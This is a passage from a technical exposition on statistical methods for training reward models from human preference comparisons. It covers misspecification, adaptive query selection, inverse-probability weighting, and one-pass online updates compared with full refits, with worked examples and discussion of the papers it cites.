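A misspecified fit can contradict a preference that everyone shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) discusses a counterexample by Ge and colleagues, which we can restate with two features, length and clarity. Two thirds of the annotators value both features equally. The other third want short responses and ignore clarity. Three responses have (length, clarity) values a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0).

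The first group ranks them a, b, c and the second ranks them c, b, a. The annotators therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three rewards equally. The only linear reward that does so has a weight of about 0.47 on length and zero on clarity. A fourth response, c′ = (−0.01, 0.02), is slightly shorter and slightly clearer than c. Both groups prefer it to c, but the reward model scores it lower because it is shorter.

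Asking about c and c′ as often as the other pairs moves the weights to about 0.41 and 0.11, but c′ still wrongly scores lower than c. Their feature difference is so short that even unanimous answers have little influence on the fit, which the disputed pairs dominate because their differences are long.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible rewards don't guarantee a solution, because the violation can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. Changing the comparisons works better. If the feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, then under suitable assumptions the linear fit respects every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real responses rarely permit such an even design, and active selection usually moves the data away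 from it.

### Estimates that depend on the run

In the examples above, the shares of queries were given. When the algorithm instead uses a wrong model to choose its queries, the fit and the choices can reinforce each other.

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, simulated LinUCB with two options and a context x that is −4 or 1 with equal probability. The first option is always better, with a mean reward of 1/2 in both contexts compared with 1/12 for the second. But in the model LinUCB used, each option's mean reward is a multiple of x, with no intercept. They ran the simulation 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, keeping every selection probability at least 0.01.

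If the first option's data come mostly from x = 1, its coefficient is about 0.5 and its predicted reward at x = −4 is about −2, so LinUCB uses the second option there. If the data come mostly from x = −4, the coefficient is about −0.125 and the predicted reward at x = 1 is also about −0.125, so LinUCB uses the second option at x = 1. Either pattern sustains itself because LinUCB rarely collects the data that would contradict it.

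In Guo and Xu's simulation, the estimates and the selection probabilities at x = −4 each formed two separate clusters. When Guo and Xu chose options at random, there was only one cluster. More data from the same run would not reveal the problem, because within a run the estimates and probabilities appear to settle.

Their remedy is to choose a collection rule that converges even if the model is wrong. The rule converges if it depends on summary statistics that converge, and if small changes in these statistics cause only small changes in the selection probabilities. A rule that gradually raises an option's probability as its score rises is therefore safer than one that switches completely at a threshold. For reward models, this favors drawing queries with probabilities that vary smoothly with their estimated information over always taking the top-ranked ones.

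### Fixing the target in advance

A convergent collection rule makes different runs approach the same estimate, but that estimate may be an approximation that fits the wrong queries. Leiner and colleagues therefore define the estimand separately from the collection rule. The analyst chooses a fixed target distribution π* over queries, and the estimand is the θ that fits best on average under π*. In the quadratic example, if π* gives all eleven settings equal weight, the best-fitting slope is 6, whichever settings the algorithm queried.

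To estimate this θ from adaptively collected data, they weight each answer by π*/π, where π is the probability with which the algorithm selected that query given the history. Let m(q) be the expected score contribution of query q at the target θ. The expected weighted contribution at any step is

Σ_q π(q) × (π*(q)/π(q)) × m(q) = Σ_q π*(q) m(q) = 0

The selection probability cancels, so the weighted score is again a martingale, as it was for a correct model without weights.

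The square-root weights of Zhang and colleagues, which stabilise the variance when the model is correct, leave the sum Σ_q √(π(q)π*(q)) m(q). For a correct model, m(q) is zero for each query separately, so any weights known before the answer are allowed. For a wrong model, the m(q) cancel only in the proportions given by π*. We can see the effect in the quadratic example by supposing that one run places 90% of its queries between 0 and 0.5, and another run only 10%, spread evenly within each range:

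| Weights | Slope with 90% low queries | Slope with 10% low queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 7.28 |
| √(π*/π) | 5.51 | 6.50 |
| π*/π | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Square-root weights bring the two runs closer together but still estimate a different line in each.

Full weights restore the target, but they make the variance depend on the history. Suppose there are two kinds of query, each with a target probability of one half. If the algorithm selects them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.56 and 5. If both kinds are equally noisy, the variance is 2.8 times what it would be with queries drawn directly from the target distribution. When the selection probabilities differ between runs, the variance does too, and the usual interval fails for the reasons given in the previous section.

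Leiner and colleagues handle the changing variance as follows.

1. Compute a first estimate with the weights π*/π.
2. For each step, estimate the variance that the weighted score contribution had, given the history at that time.
3. Divide each contribution by the square root of its estimated variance. With several parameters, this is a matrix operation.
4. Solve for θ again and build the confidence region from the rescaled contributions.

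The division in step 3 doesn't change the target. The variance depends only on the history before the algorithm draws the query, so the division rescales all possible queries at that step by the same amount, whereas a square-root weight depends on which query is drawn.

Step 2 is difficult because each step of data collection yields only one answer. But the variance depends on the history only through the selection probabilities, which the analyst knows. The rest depends on how outcomes behave for a given query, which separate prediction models can learn from the accumulated data. The method also needs a sample of contexts not used in the experiment, either from outside or set aside during collection. For a reward model these would be prompts, which are much cheaper than answers. As with square-root weights, every query in the target must have a selection probability above some fixed floor.

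### Coverage in simulated trials

Leiner and colleagues tested the method on data built from a ten-year study of people with osteoarthritis. They kept the patients' real characteristics, added invented treatments with known effects, and made several treatments equally good so that bandit algorithms had no single best choice. The intervals had 90% nominal coverage.

Confidence intervals from ordinary unweighted fits covered the target too rarely under every adaptive rule, and reached the nominal level only when treatments were assigned uniformly at random. Square-root weights and Guo and Xu's method both needed many more observations to reach 90% coverage, and neither reached it under Thompson sampling. Guo and Xu's method uses full inverse-probability weights but assumes that the selection probabilities converge. The new method reached nominal coverage throughout. Its intervals were noticeably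 wider with part of the data set aside than with an outside sample. Reusing the same data for both purposes worked about as well as using an outside sample, though there is no proof that it should.

The fitted model in these trials had only one mean per treatment, so the experiment tests the effect of leaving out patient characteristics combined with unstable selection. It doesn't test the effect of fitting a wrong curve, like the straight line above. A reward model with thousands of weights would also need a much larger variance matrix at every step.

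A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for extra prediction models and data splitting by reweighting past score contributions to estimate the changing variance. It also identifies an intermediate case in which the variance settles down within each run, but at a level that differs between runs. In that case, dividing the summed score contributions by the square root of their summed squares is enough. Both methods still require known selection probabilities.

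### Should training use the weights?

When the model is wrong, valid inference about a fixed target requires inverse-probability weights. These weights may not produce a better reward model, because they increase variance and the bias they remove may be small.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied this before most work on active reward modelling. In their setting, an algorithm picks M items one at a time from a pool of N and never picks the same item twice. Plain inverse-probability weights are wrong here, because items already chosen can't come up again. They give the m-th item the weight

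v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ]

where q_m is the probability of picking that item from the N − m + 1 that remain. For any fixed parameter value, the weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on the population that the pool represents.

If the algorithm picks uniformly, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose it picks 100 items from a pool of 1,000. If the first item was ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform picking, its weight is 0.19. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is 9.1. As M approaches N, all the weights approach 1, since the sample then contains nearly the whole pool. The algorithm must give every remaining item a positive probability of being picked.

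Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights clearly improved a linear regression fitted to nonlinear data. Even with few labels, the weighted line was close to the one they would have fitted to the fully labelled pool. They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify small images. The weights again removed the bias in the estimated loss, and on one dataset they also lowered its variance. But the networks trained with weights were no better, and often slightly worse, than those trained without them.

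They explain this with two biases of opposite sign. An active algorithm picks hard examples, so the unweighted training loss overstates the loss on typical ones, while overfitting makes the training loss too low. The linear regression hardly overfit, so removing the selection bias helped. In the neural network, the overfitting bias was about as large as the selection bias or larger, so removing only the selection bias could increase the total bias.

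The formula for the limit also suggests that if a network is flexible enough to fit every kind of query, different selection rules lead to much the same function wherever they collect data, because there is little misspecification. A large reward model is probably closer to this case, but adding parameters to its reward function doesn't fix the failures of the Bradley-Terry assumption caused by disagreement and intransitivity.

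*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses a related problem. Its method starts with comparisons of responses from an initial policy. As training changes the policy, the method retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, weighting each pair by how much more probable its two responses have become. This targets the current policy's distribution of responses without new labels.

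On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference 62.9% of the time, and their method raised this to 73.6%. A larger reward model supplied both the training answers and the verdicts. The gain is substantial, but it isn't strong evidence for weighting:

- To control the variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014.
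- The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version. In a separate single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.
- Neither of the two ablations in that comparison retrains the reward model with equal weights, so even the remaining four points may not come from the weighting.

They did use unflattened weights in a toy problem whose reward model was a network with only four hidden units. With these weights, the policy came close to the optimum, while standard training stalled. This fits the earlier pattern, in which weighting helps when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere.

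For a linear reward model on fixed features, weighting is therefore worth trying if the queries differ markedly from the target distribution and the selection probabilities aren't tiny. For a large network trained end to end, the evidence doesn't justify it as a default. Recording the selection probabilities is sensible in both cases, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later and they are also useful for weighting test data. But weighting only changes where a wrong model makes its errors. If the errors arise because the features omit clarity, adding it removes them.

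## Must the model be refitted on all the data?

The model often doesn't need to be refitted on all the data. In linear regression, a few running totals give exactly the same estimate as a full refit. Reward models built on the logistic function generally have no such exact shortcut, but a developer can replace the old data with a fixed-size summary and lose little precision, provided the summary records how much information the old data gave about each direction. Rules that keep only the latest estimate or the latest batch lose much more precision.

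### A mean from ten batches

Suppose 1,000 independent observations arrive in ten batches of 100, and we want their mean. A running total and a count are enough to reproduce the full average after every batch. We could also average the latest batch alone, or correct the current estimate m by a constant step after each observation y:

m ← m + 0.1(y − m)

The table gives the standard error after the last batch, in units of the standard deviation of one observation.

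| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Full refit, or running total and count | 0.032 |
| Latest batch only | 0.10 |
| Constant step of 0.1 | 0.23 |

The constant step does worst, although it has used every observation. Each update multiplies the old error by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the new noise, so the variance v settles at about 0.053, the solution of v = 0.81v + 0.01. An average of just 19 observations has the same variance. The first 900 observations together have less than 0.003% of the weight.

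With a smaller step, earlier values keep more of their weight. At a step of 0.002, the variance is about as low as for the full average, but the arbitrary starting value still has a weight of 13.5% after 1,000 observations. A step of 1/n at the n-th observation avoids both the extra variance and the dependence on the starting value, because it reproduces the running average exactly.

Update rules for reward models differ in the same way, by what they keep and what they lose.

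| Update | Kept between batches | Compared with a full refit |
|---|---|---|
| Running sums or win counts | All that the likelihood needs | Same estimate |
| Information-weighted batches, or one Newton step | Estimate and information matrix | Same precision in large samples |
| One-pass update | Estimate and information matrix | Error bound of the same order |
| Constant-step gradient update | Estimate | Error stops shrinking |
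| Latest-batch fit | Nothing | Precision of one batch |

### Summaries that lose nothing

The least squares estimate is V⁻¹b, where V = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ is the design matrix and b = Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ. Each new observation adds one term to each sum, so the old observations can be deleted, however the algorithm chose them.

Something similar works for Bradley-Terry comparisons among a fixed set of items. Let rᵢ be the reward of item i and wᵢⱼ the number of times annotators preferred i to j. The log-likelihood is

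Σ_{i<j} [ wᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + wⱼᵢ log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ) ]

so the win counts contain everything the data reveal about the rewards. Fifty stored responses to one prompt form 1,225 pairs, which need 2,450 counts whether annotators give a thousand answers or a million. The fit still requires an iterative algorithm, but its cost depends on the number of pairs and not on the number of answers. This also works for a reward model with features if the pool of queries is finite and annotators answer the same queries repeatedly. It saves nothing if every query is new.

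### Why logistic regression needs its old queries

With continuous features, the log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model is

ℓ(θ) = θ·Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ − Σᵢ log(1 + e^(θ·zᵢ))

The answers appear only in Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ, a d-dimensional running sum, so they need no separate storage. The other sum is the obstacle, because it is a function of θ whose shape depends on every query.

No fixed-size summary can reproduce that function for all possible histories. With a single feature, the curvature of a query's term falls like z²e^(−|z|θ) for large θ, where z is the query's feature difference, so the queries with the smallest |z| dominate there. One could read off that smallest value and the number of queries that share it from the curve alone, subtract their terms, and repeat for the next value. The function therefore encodes the size of every past feature difference, and the information it holds grows with the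 data. A later batch may move the maximum to any part of the curve, so an exact update needs the whole curve.

Here are two histories that look identical if one stores only the estimate and the Fisher information. In both, the next batch has 100 queries with a feature difference of 1, and 90 of the answers favour a.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Past queries | 100 with z = 1 | 4 with z = 5 |
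| Answers favouring a | 50 | 2 |
| Estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher information at the estimate | 25 | 25 |
| Estimate after the next batch (full refit) | 0.85 | 1.39 |

At θ = 0, the four long queries are as informative as the hundred short ones. Once the estimate moves away from zero, the model predicts the long queries' answers with near certainty. Those queries then provide almost no information, so they constrain further changes in the estimate much less.

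A full refit needs the old queries but not the old estimate. The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is −I(θ), so the log-likelihood is concave, and strictly concave if the queries cover every direction. It then has at most one maximum, and an optimiser that runs to convergence finds the same one from any starting point. Starting from the previous estimate saves time without changing the result. The result can depend on the starting point if the optimiser stops early, or if the model is a neural network, whose log-likelihood is not concave.

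### Combining batch estimates

Instead of storing queries, one can fit each batch separately and average the fits. If batch k gives the estimate θ̂ₖ with information Iₖ, the combined estimate is

θ̄ = ( Σₖ Iₖ )⁻¹ Σₖ Iₖθ̂ₖ

Only the two sums need to be stored. With a single feature, the combined estimate is a weighted average of the batch estimates, with more weight on more informative batches. In large samples it is as precise as a full refit, but each batch must be large, not just the total.

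A logistic estimate from m answers has a bias of order 1/m. Averaging the estimates from K such batches does not reduce this bias, but it shrinks the standard error to order 1/√(Km). The ratio of bias to standard error is therefore of order √(K/m), which is small only if there are far fewer batches than answers per batch.

Suppose annotators make 10,000 comparisons between options whose true rewards differ by 2, so that they choose the higher-reward option 88% of the time. A full refit estimates this difference with a standard error of 0.031.

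| Answers per batch | Batches | Bias of combined estimate | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | −0.004 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.037 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | −0.48 | 16 |

In the last row, 28% of the batches consist of ten answers that all favour a. Each such batch has an infinite maximum likelihood estimate, where the information is zero, so the formula gives it no weight. The combined estimate therefore leaves out the strongest evidence in favour of a and settles near 1.52, however many batches arrive.

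With many features, nearly every batch has no finite estimate of its own. If a batch has at most d answers, where d is the number of features, and their feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, and scaling those weights up always increases the likelihood.

### One Newton step

A better use of a small batch is to correct the existing estimate with it. Near its maximum θ̂, the log-likelihood of the past is approximately −½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), where H is the stored information. Approximating the new batch by a quadratic at the same point and maximising the sum gives

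θ̂ ← θ̂ + (H + I_new)⁻¹ s_new

where s_new and I_new are the score and information of the new batch at the old estimate. Afterwards I_new joins H, and the batch can be deleted. This is one step of Newton's method.

A unanimous batch causes no difficulty here. Suppose 88 of the first 100 answers favour a, which gives an estimate of 1.992 and an information of 10.56. The next ten answers all favour a. Their score is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 and their information is 1.056, so the estimate rises by 1.2/(10.56 + 1.056) = 0.103, to 2.096. A full refit to the 110 answers gives 2.100.

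Small batches are acceptable because the quadratic approximation improves as data accumulate. After n answers, the estimate's error is of order 1/√n, and the approximation distorts the next answer's contribution to the score by an amount of order 1/n. These distortions add up to roughly log n. The total information is of order n, so they shift the estimate by roughly (log n)/n, much less than its standard error. This argument assumes that the first estimate is already reasonably good and that information grows in every direction.

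When the estimate is far off, a single Newton step can fail badly. Suppose 149 of 150 answers favour a, giving an estimate of 5.00, and the next ten split evenly, perhaps because the annotators' standards have changed. The Newton step moves the estimate to 0.35, but a full refit gives 3.25. The logistic curve is almost flat at 5.00, so the stored information greatly understates how much a lower estimate would reduce the likelihood of the old answers. Using the exact log-likelihood of the new batch only partly corrects this, giving about 1.6, because the old answers are still summarised by a quadratic fitted at 5.00.

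### The one-pass update

Bandit researchers have developed versions of this update with proven error bounds. *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015) replaced a logistic model's stored history with an online version of Newton's method. Later work, including a 2022 method by Faury and colleagues, stored the information evaluated at the current estimate instead of a worst-case value. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to reward models. This is the final title of the pipeline paper from the opening section.

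Their method is a form of online mirror descent, a family of algorithms in which each update balances the loss on the newest observation against the distance from the current estimate. The stored matrix H defines this distance, so the estimate moves more easily in unexplored directions than in well-explored ones. H starts as λ times the identity matrix. After a query with feature difference z, answer y and fitted probability p̂ that a is preferred, the algorithm does the following.

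1. Compute H̃ = H + η p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ, where η is a step size.
2. Move the estimate to θ + η H̃⁻¹(y − p̂)z.
3. If the new weights are longer than the permitted length W, replace them with the nearest permitted weights, measuring distance with H̃.
4. Recompute p̂ at the new estimate and add p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ to H.
5. Delete the query and the answer.

Faury and colleagues' version uses the exact loss of the new answer instead of its quadratic approximation, so it needs an inner optimisation whose length at round t grows like log t, whereas steps 1 and 2 are explicit formulas.

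The role of η becomes clearer if we rewrite step 2 as

θ + ( H/η + p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ )⁻¹ (y − p̂)z

This is the Newton step with all past information divided by η. The theory sets η = ½ log 2 + W + 1 when every response's feature vector has length at most one. For W = 2, η is 3.35, so past information gets less than a third of its actual weight. In the example with 88 of 100 answers favouring a, one further answer favouring b lowers the estimate from 1.99 to 1.91 under a full refit. The one-pass update lowers it to 1.72 if its stored information is also 10.56.

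These larger steps leave the estimate less accurate than a full refit, even with many answers. Once H grows steadily with the number of answers n, each update multiplies the error by about 1 − η/n and adds noise proportional to η/n. The variance then settles at η²/(2η − 1) times that of a full refit. This factor is 1.5 for W = 1, 2.0 for W = 2 and 3.4 for W = 5. At the theoretical setting with W = 2, the one-pass estimate is therefore about as accurate as a full refit to half the answers. With η = 1 the factor would be one, as for the Newton step, but the proof doesn't cover that choice.

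### The confidence set

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ₀ satisfy

(θ₀ − θ̃)ᵀ H (θ₀ − θ̃) ≤ β²

at every round t, where θ̃ is the one-pass estimate and β is of order √d (log(t/δ))². The curvature constant κ does not appear in β, because H already counts each query at its own rate.

The proof first shows that the squared error on the left is at most 2η times the difference between two total losses, apart from terms for regularisation and the size of the steps. One is the total loss of the true weights. The other is the total obtained by scoring each answer with the estimate computed after seeing it. Because that estimate depends on the answer, the usual martingale argument doesn't apply. Li and colleagues therefore compare both with a third set of predictions. For each query, they average the predicted probability over a normal distribution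 of weights around the estimate before the update. These predictions don't depend on the new answer, so a martingale argument limits how far they can outperform the true weights. A separate calculation limits how far the updated estimates can outperform the averaged predictions.

Their claim to improve on earlier bounds by a factor of √κ holds for bounds that measure the error with V and multiply by κ, but not for the bound that Das and colleagues prove for the full refit. That bound also measures the error with the information matrix and has no κ in its radius, which grows like √(d log t), slightly more slowly than the one-pass radius. The advantage of the one-pass method over a full refit is that it takes less computation.

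The constants are also too large for the bound to be informative about a model of the size Li and colleagues trained. The required λ is 84√2 η(d + W), again for features of length at most one. For d = 4,096 and W = 1, it is about 1.14 million, whereas they used at most 0.8 in their experiments. Thirty thousand answers supply a total information of at most 30,000, shared among all directions, so the required regularisation far outweighs the data. The estimate could move no more than 0.12 from its starting point at zero. The 95% confidence set from the proof has a radius of more than 13 in every direction, but no two permitted weight vectors are more than 2 apart, so the set contains every permitted reward model.

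*Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the same kind of update to models for other types of outcome. Its error bound also does not depend on κ, and each update takes on the order of d³ operations, however much data has been collected.

### The selection rule

For active collection, Li and colleagues choose the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

√( zᵀH⁻¹z )

This is the uncertainty about the reward difference, up to the factor β. Das and colleagues use the same rule with H recomputed at each refit.

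The rule resembles D-optimality but omits the factor p̂(1 − p̂) for the candidate query, so it does not account for how predictable the candidate's answer is. In the three-query example from the opening section, with the information computed at the true weights, the squared uncertainty zᵀI⁻¹z is 3.8 for query 1, 2.9 for query 2 and 73 for query 3. D-optimality would repeat query 1, but this rule selects query 3, whose answer is 99.3% predictable. Each repetition of query 3 adds so little information that, with the weights held fixed, the rule would select it about 40 times before switching to query 1.

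The 40 answers to query 3 help with the policy guarantee, which concerns the sizes of reward differences, because query 3 is the only one of the three with a very uncertain difference. A team that only needs the correct ranking would gain almost nothing from them.

Li and colleagues use a different rule for a deployed assistant, where users see both responses. The rule picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then a second one that maximises estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about its difference from the first. Their measure of regret averages the shortfalls of the two responses, so the algorithm can't keep regret low by pairing one good response with a random one. The total regret after T prompts is at most of order d√(κT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

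### The same policy guarantee at a lower cost

With active collection, both methods finally use a policy that picks the response with the highest reward under the average of all the estimates made along the way. The bound on its suboptimality gap has nearly the same proof in both papers:

1. For a given prompt, let z be the feature difference between the best response and the one the policy picks. The policy prefers its own choice under the average estimate, so the gap is at most the average over rounds of z·(θ₀ − θ̃ₜ), where θ̃ₜ is the estimate at round t.
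2. The confidence set limits each of these terms to β√(zᵀHₜ⁻¹z), where Hₜ is the matrix at round t.
3. The algorithm always queried the most uncertain pair, so √(zᵀHₜ⁻¹z) is no larger than the uncertainty of the query it asked at round t.
4. Those uncertainties can't all stay large, because each query reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. Their sum over T rounds is at most of order √(κdT), ignoring logarithms. Here κ enters, since an answer may supply as little as 1/κ of the information that V records.
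5. Dividing by T and multiplying by β, which is of order √d, gives a gap of order d√(κ/T).

The argument holds for each prompt separately, so it covers the worst prompt as well as the average. Only the confidence set in step 2 depends on how the algorithm updates its estimate.

| | Full refit (Das and colleagues) | One-pass update (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gap | d√(κ/T) | d√(κ/T) |
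| Time at round t | t log t | constant |
| Total time for T answers | T² log T | T |
| Storage | grows with T | constant |

The refit takes t log t because the optimiser needs about log t passes over t answers to make its own error negligible.

Das and colleagues also prove that no method of collecting and analysing T answers can guarantee a gap smaller than order d/√T. In their construction every weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T, which is too small for T answers to determine its sign reliably. Each wrong sign adds about 1/√T to the gap, and there are d weights. The dependence of both methods on d and T is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. Whether the factor √κ can be removed is an open question. Das and colleagues conjecture that it can't, because the gap measures rewards and not the probabilities of answers.

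In the abstract of the final version, Li and colleagues describe updates that take constant time and need no stored history. The time and memory needed don't grow with T, but they do grow with the number of features, d. With 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries, as many as the feature differences of 4,096 queries, so the method saves memory only after more than 4,096 answers. A standard formula for updating a matrix inverse reduces the time per answer from d³ to d² operations. A pass over t old answers takes about td operations, so the one-pass update becomes faster than a refit after roughly 600 answers, if we ignore constants.

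Neither figure includes the search for the next query. Rescoring a pool of 64,000 pairs takes at least 64,000 × d operations, about 16 times as many as the update.

### Where uniform sampling fails

Das and colleagues' example from the opening section, in which uniform sampling misses one prompt, has two features and N prompts, each with two responses. The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so response a is better by α/2 on every prompt.

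Suppose none of T uniformly drawn prompts is the odd one, and annotators prefer a every time. The likelihood then increases with the first weight, and the weights of length at most α that maximise it are (α, 0). These weights correctly favour a on the ordinary prompts, but they give a difference of −α/2 on the odd prompt, so the policy picks the worse response there and loses α/2.

Setting α = 2 log(N − 1) makes unanimous answers likely. The failure then has probability (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 queries, it happens about 98% of the time and lowers the reward on the odd prompt by 9.2. The active rule avoids this failure because, after one ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the most uncertain reward difference, so the algorithm queries it next.

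However, the theorem for the active method doesn't establish this advantage. In the example, κ is about N², or 100 million, because the weights may be long enough to make some answers almost certain. Even without its constants, the bound d√(κ/T) is 2,000 after 100 queries and falls below 9.2 only after about 4.7 million. By then, uniform sampling would have selected the odd prompt hundreds of times.

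Their experiments give more direct support. In one task, the small language model GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier judged the completions. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the 8,000 available comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. After policy training, the active method's responses beat the initial model's 72% of the time, compared with 54% for random selection. In a dialogue task with the model Gemma-2b, the figures were 55% and 40%. For the dialogue task, they built the training pool so that more than half of its pairs had nearly equal rewards, which they said would highlight the value of careful selection.

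After each batch in these experiments, the practical algorithm takes gradient steps on all data so far, starting from the previous estimate, which is not a full refit in the strict sense. It measures uncertainty with V instead of the information matrix. V is a running sum, so the selection rule could work without the old queries, but the gradient steps need them.

### Updates that forget

Fitting a reward model to only the latest batch can do worse than the mean example suggests, because an adaptive algorithm changes which kinds of pairs it selects. Suppose the early batches contain clarity pairs and the latest one contains only accuracy pairs. A fit to the latest batch alone has no information about the clarity weight, whereas the one-pass method would still have the earlier information in θ and H.

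A constant-step gradient update, θ ← θ + a(y − p̂)z, keeps the clarity weight in this situation because accuracy pairs don't change it. But the weights that the queries test keep fluctuating. For one feature and queries with z = 1, the variance of the estimate levels off near a/2. A step of 0.1 therefore leaves a standard error of about 0.22 however many answers are collected, whereas a full refit to 1,000 informative answers has a standard error of about 0.06.

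Averaging the successive estimates recovers most of this loss. In the mean example, the average of the 1,000 constant-step estimates differs from the full average by only one hundredth of the difference between the last estimate and the starting value. In a logistic model, the same calculation applies to the fitted probabilities instead of the weights, so the averaged weights keep a small bias that depends on the step size.

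Forgetting old data can help if the annotators' standards drift. Suppose the true mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations just before the last of the ten batches. The average over all ten batches is too low by 0.27, while the average of the latest batch alone is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.10. A compromise is to divide the old information by a chosen factor before each update, which explicitly sets how quickly old data lose weight.

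### The experiment on Llama-3-8B

Even d² operations per update are a lot of computation for large models, so Li and colleagues changed their algorithm before running it. The theorems do not apply to the changed version. Each update replaces the stored H with the curvature of the current loss plus a damping term that increases up to 0.8 during training, and replaces the matrix inverse with three iterations of an approximate solver. The damping shrinks later steps, as a growing H would, but it is the same in every direction, so it does not reflect which directions the earlier queries covered. The researchers also changed the selection rule to pick the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward for each prompt. This tends to favour pairs for which the model already predicts the preference with high confidence.

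The active experiment used 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. Each update used eight comparisons. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response received the higher reward.

| Update and selection | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B time (s) | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
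| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 4,876 | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, active | 69.82 ± 0.4 | 4,982 | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 |
| One-pass, random | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 1,456 | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 |
| One-pass, active | 70.43 ± 0.3 | 1,489 | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast as maximum likelihood on both models. With active selection, it was 0.6 points more accurate on Llama and 0.1 points less accurate on Qwen. With random selection, it was about half a point less accurate on both. Given the reported variation, the two methods could be equally accurate. The results also don't show that active selection helps in general, since its only clear gain was for the one-pass method on Llama.

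The one-pass method also saves much less time than would be expected from a comparison with full refits. With 800 batches of eight, refitting after every batch would mean processing 320,400 batches, even with a single pass per refit, about 400 times as many as the 800 the one-pass method processes. Either shared work, such as computing the features, took up most of the time, or the maximum likelihood baseline, which used stochastic gradient descent, did far less work than repeated full refits.

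In a separate test on 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method reached a lower loss with fewer answers than maximum likelihood. The difference narrowed when both methods used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients. Li and colleagues think Adam already captures some of the curvature information that gave their update its advantage.

They also measured κ during training as 172 ± 85, which corresponds to a largest reward difference of about 5. With d = 4,096 features and T = 6,400 answers, d√(κ/T) is about 670, so the bound that the two methods share is too loose to predict how well either would do.

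## How much data can be collected between updates?

Updating after every answer is rarely practical, because annotators work in parallel and their answers may take days to arrive. Most teams therefore send out queries in batches, which can waste answers in two ways. The algorithm picks the whole batch with one estimate, which is out of date by the end of the batch, and it may pick many queries that are nearly the same. Only more frequent updates can keep the estimate current, but the algorithm can avoid picking near-duplicate queries without waiting for any answers.

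### Updating when the determinant doubles

An outdated estimate does little harm if the queries since the last update have added little information. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári) applies this idea to linear regression by updating the estimate only when the determinant of the design matrix V has grown by a chosen factor, such as 2. V depends on the queries but not on the answers, so the algorithm can track the determinant while annotators are still working.

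Let V_old be the matrix at the last update and V_now the matrix including every query sent since. Both have a small positive number λ added to each diagonal entry. The rule limits how far the old matrix can misjudge √(zᵀV⁻¹z), the uncertainty about a reward difference:

1. New queries only add to V, so the eigenvalues of V_old^(−1/2) V_now V_old^(−1/2), which measure growth in different directions, are all at least 1.
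2. The product of these eigenvalues is det V_now / det V_old, which is at most 2 until the rule triggers an update. Since none is below 1, none can exceed 2.
3. Therefore zᵀV_old⁻¹z is at most 2 zᵀV_now⁻¹z for every z, and the old matrix overstates the uncertainty by a factor of at most √2.

The number of updates is limited because the determinant can't double indefinitely. It starts at λᵈ. If no feature difference is longer than 1, the eigenvalues of V add up to at most dλ + T after T queries, so the determinant is at most (λ + T/d)ᵈ. The number of doublings is then at most

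d log₂( 1 + T/(dλ) )

For d = 10, T = 100,000 and λ = 1, this is about 133. The batches get longer as data accumulate. If the queries cover all directions evenly, the next update comes after about 72 more answers when there are 1,000 already, and after about 3,600 more when there are 50,000.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that the main term of their regret bound grows by a factor of only √2 under this rule. In a simulation with two features and 10,000 rounds, regret hardly changed and computation fell by a factor of about 350. When the options in each round can be arbitrary, no rule can use far fewer updates and keep regret of order √T. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives the optimal number of updates for that regret as d log T, up to smaller factors.

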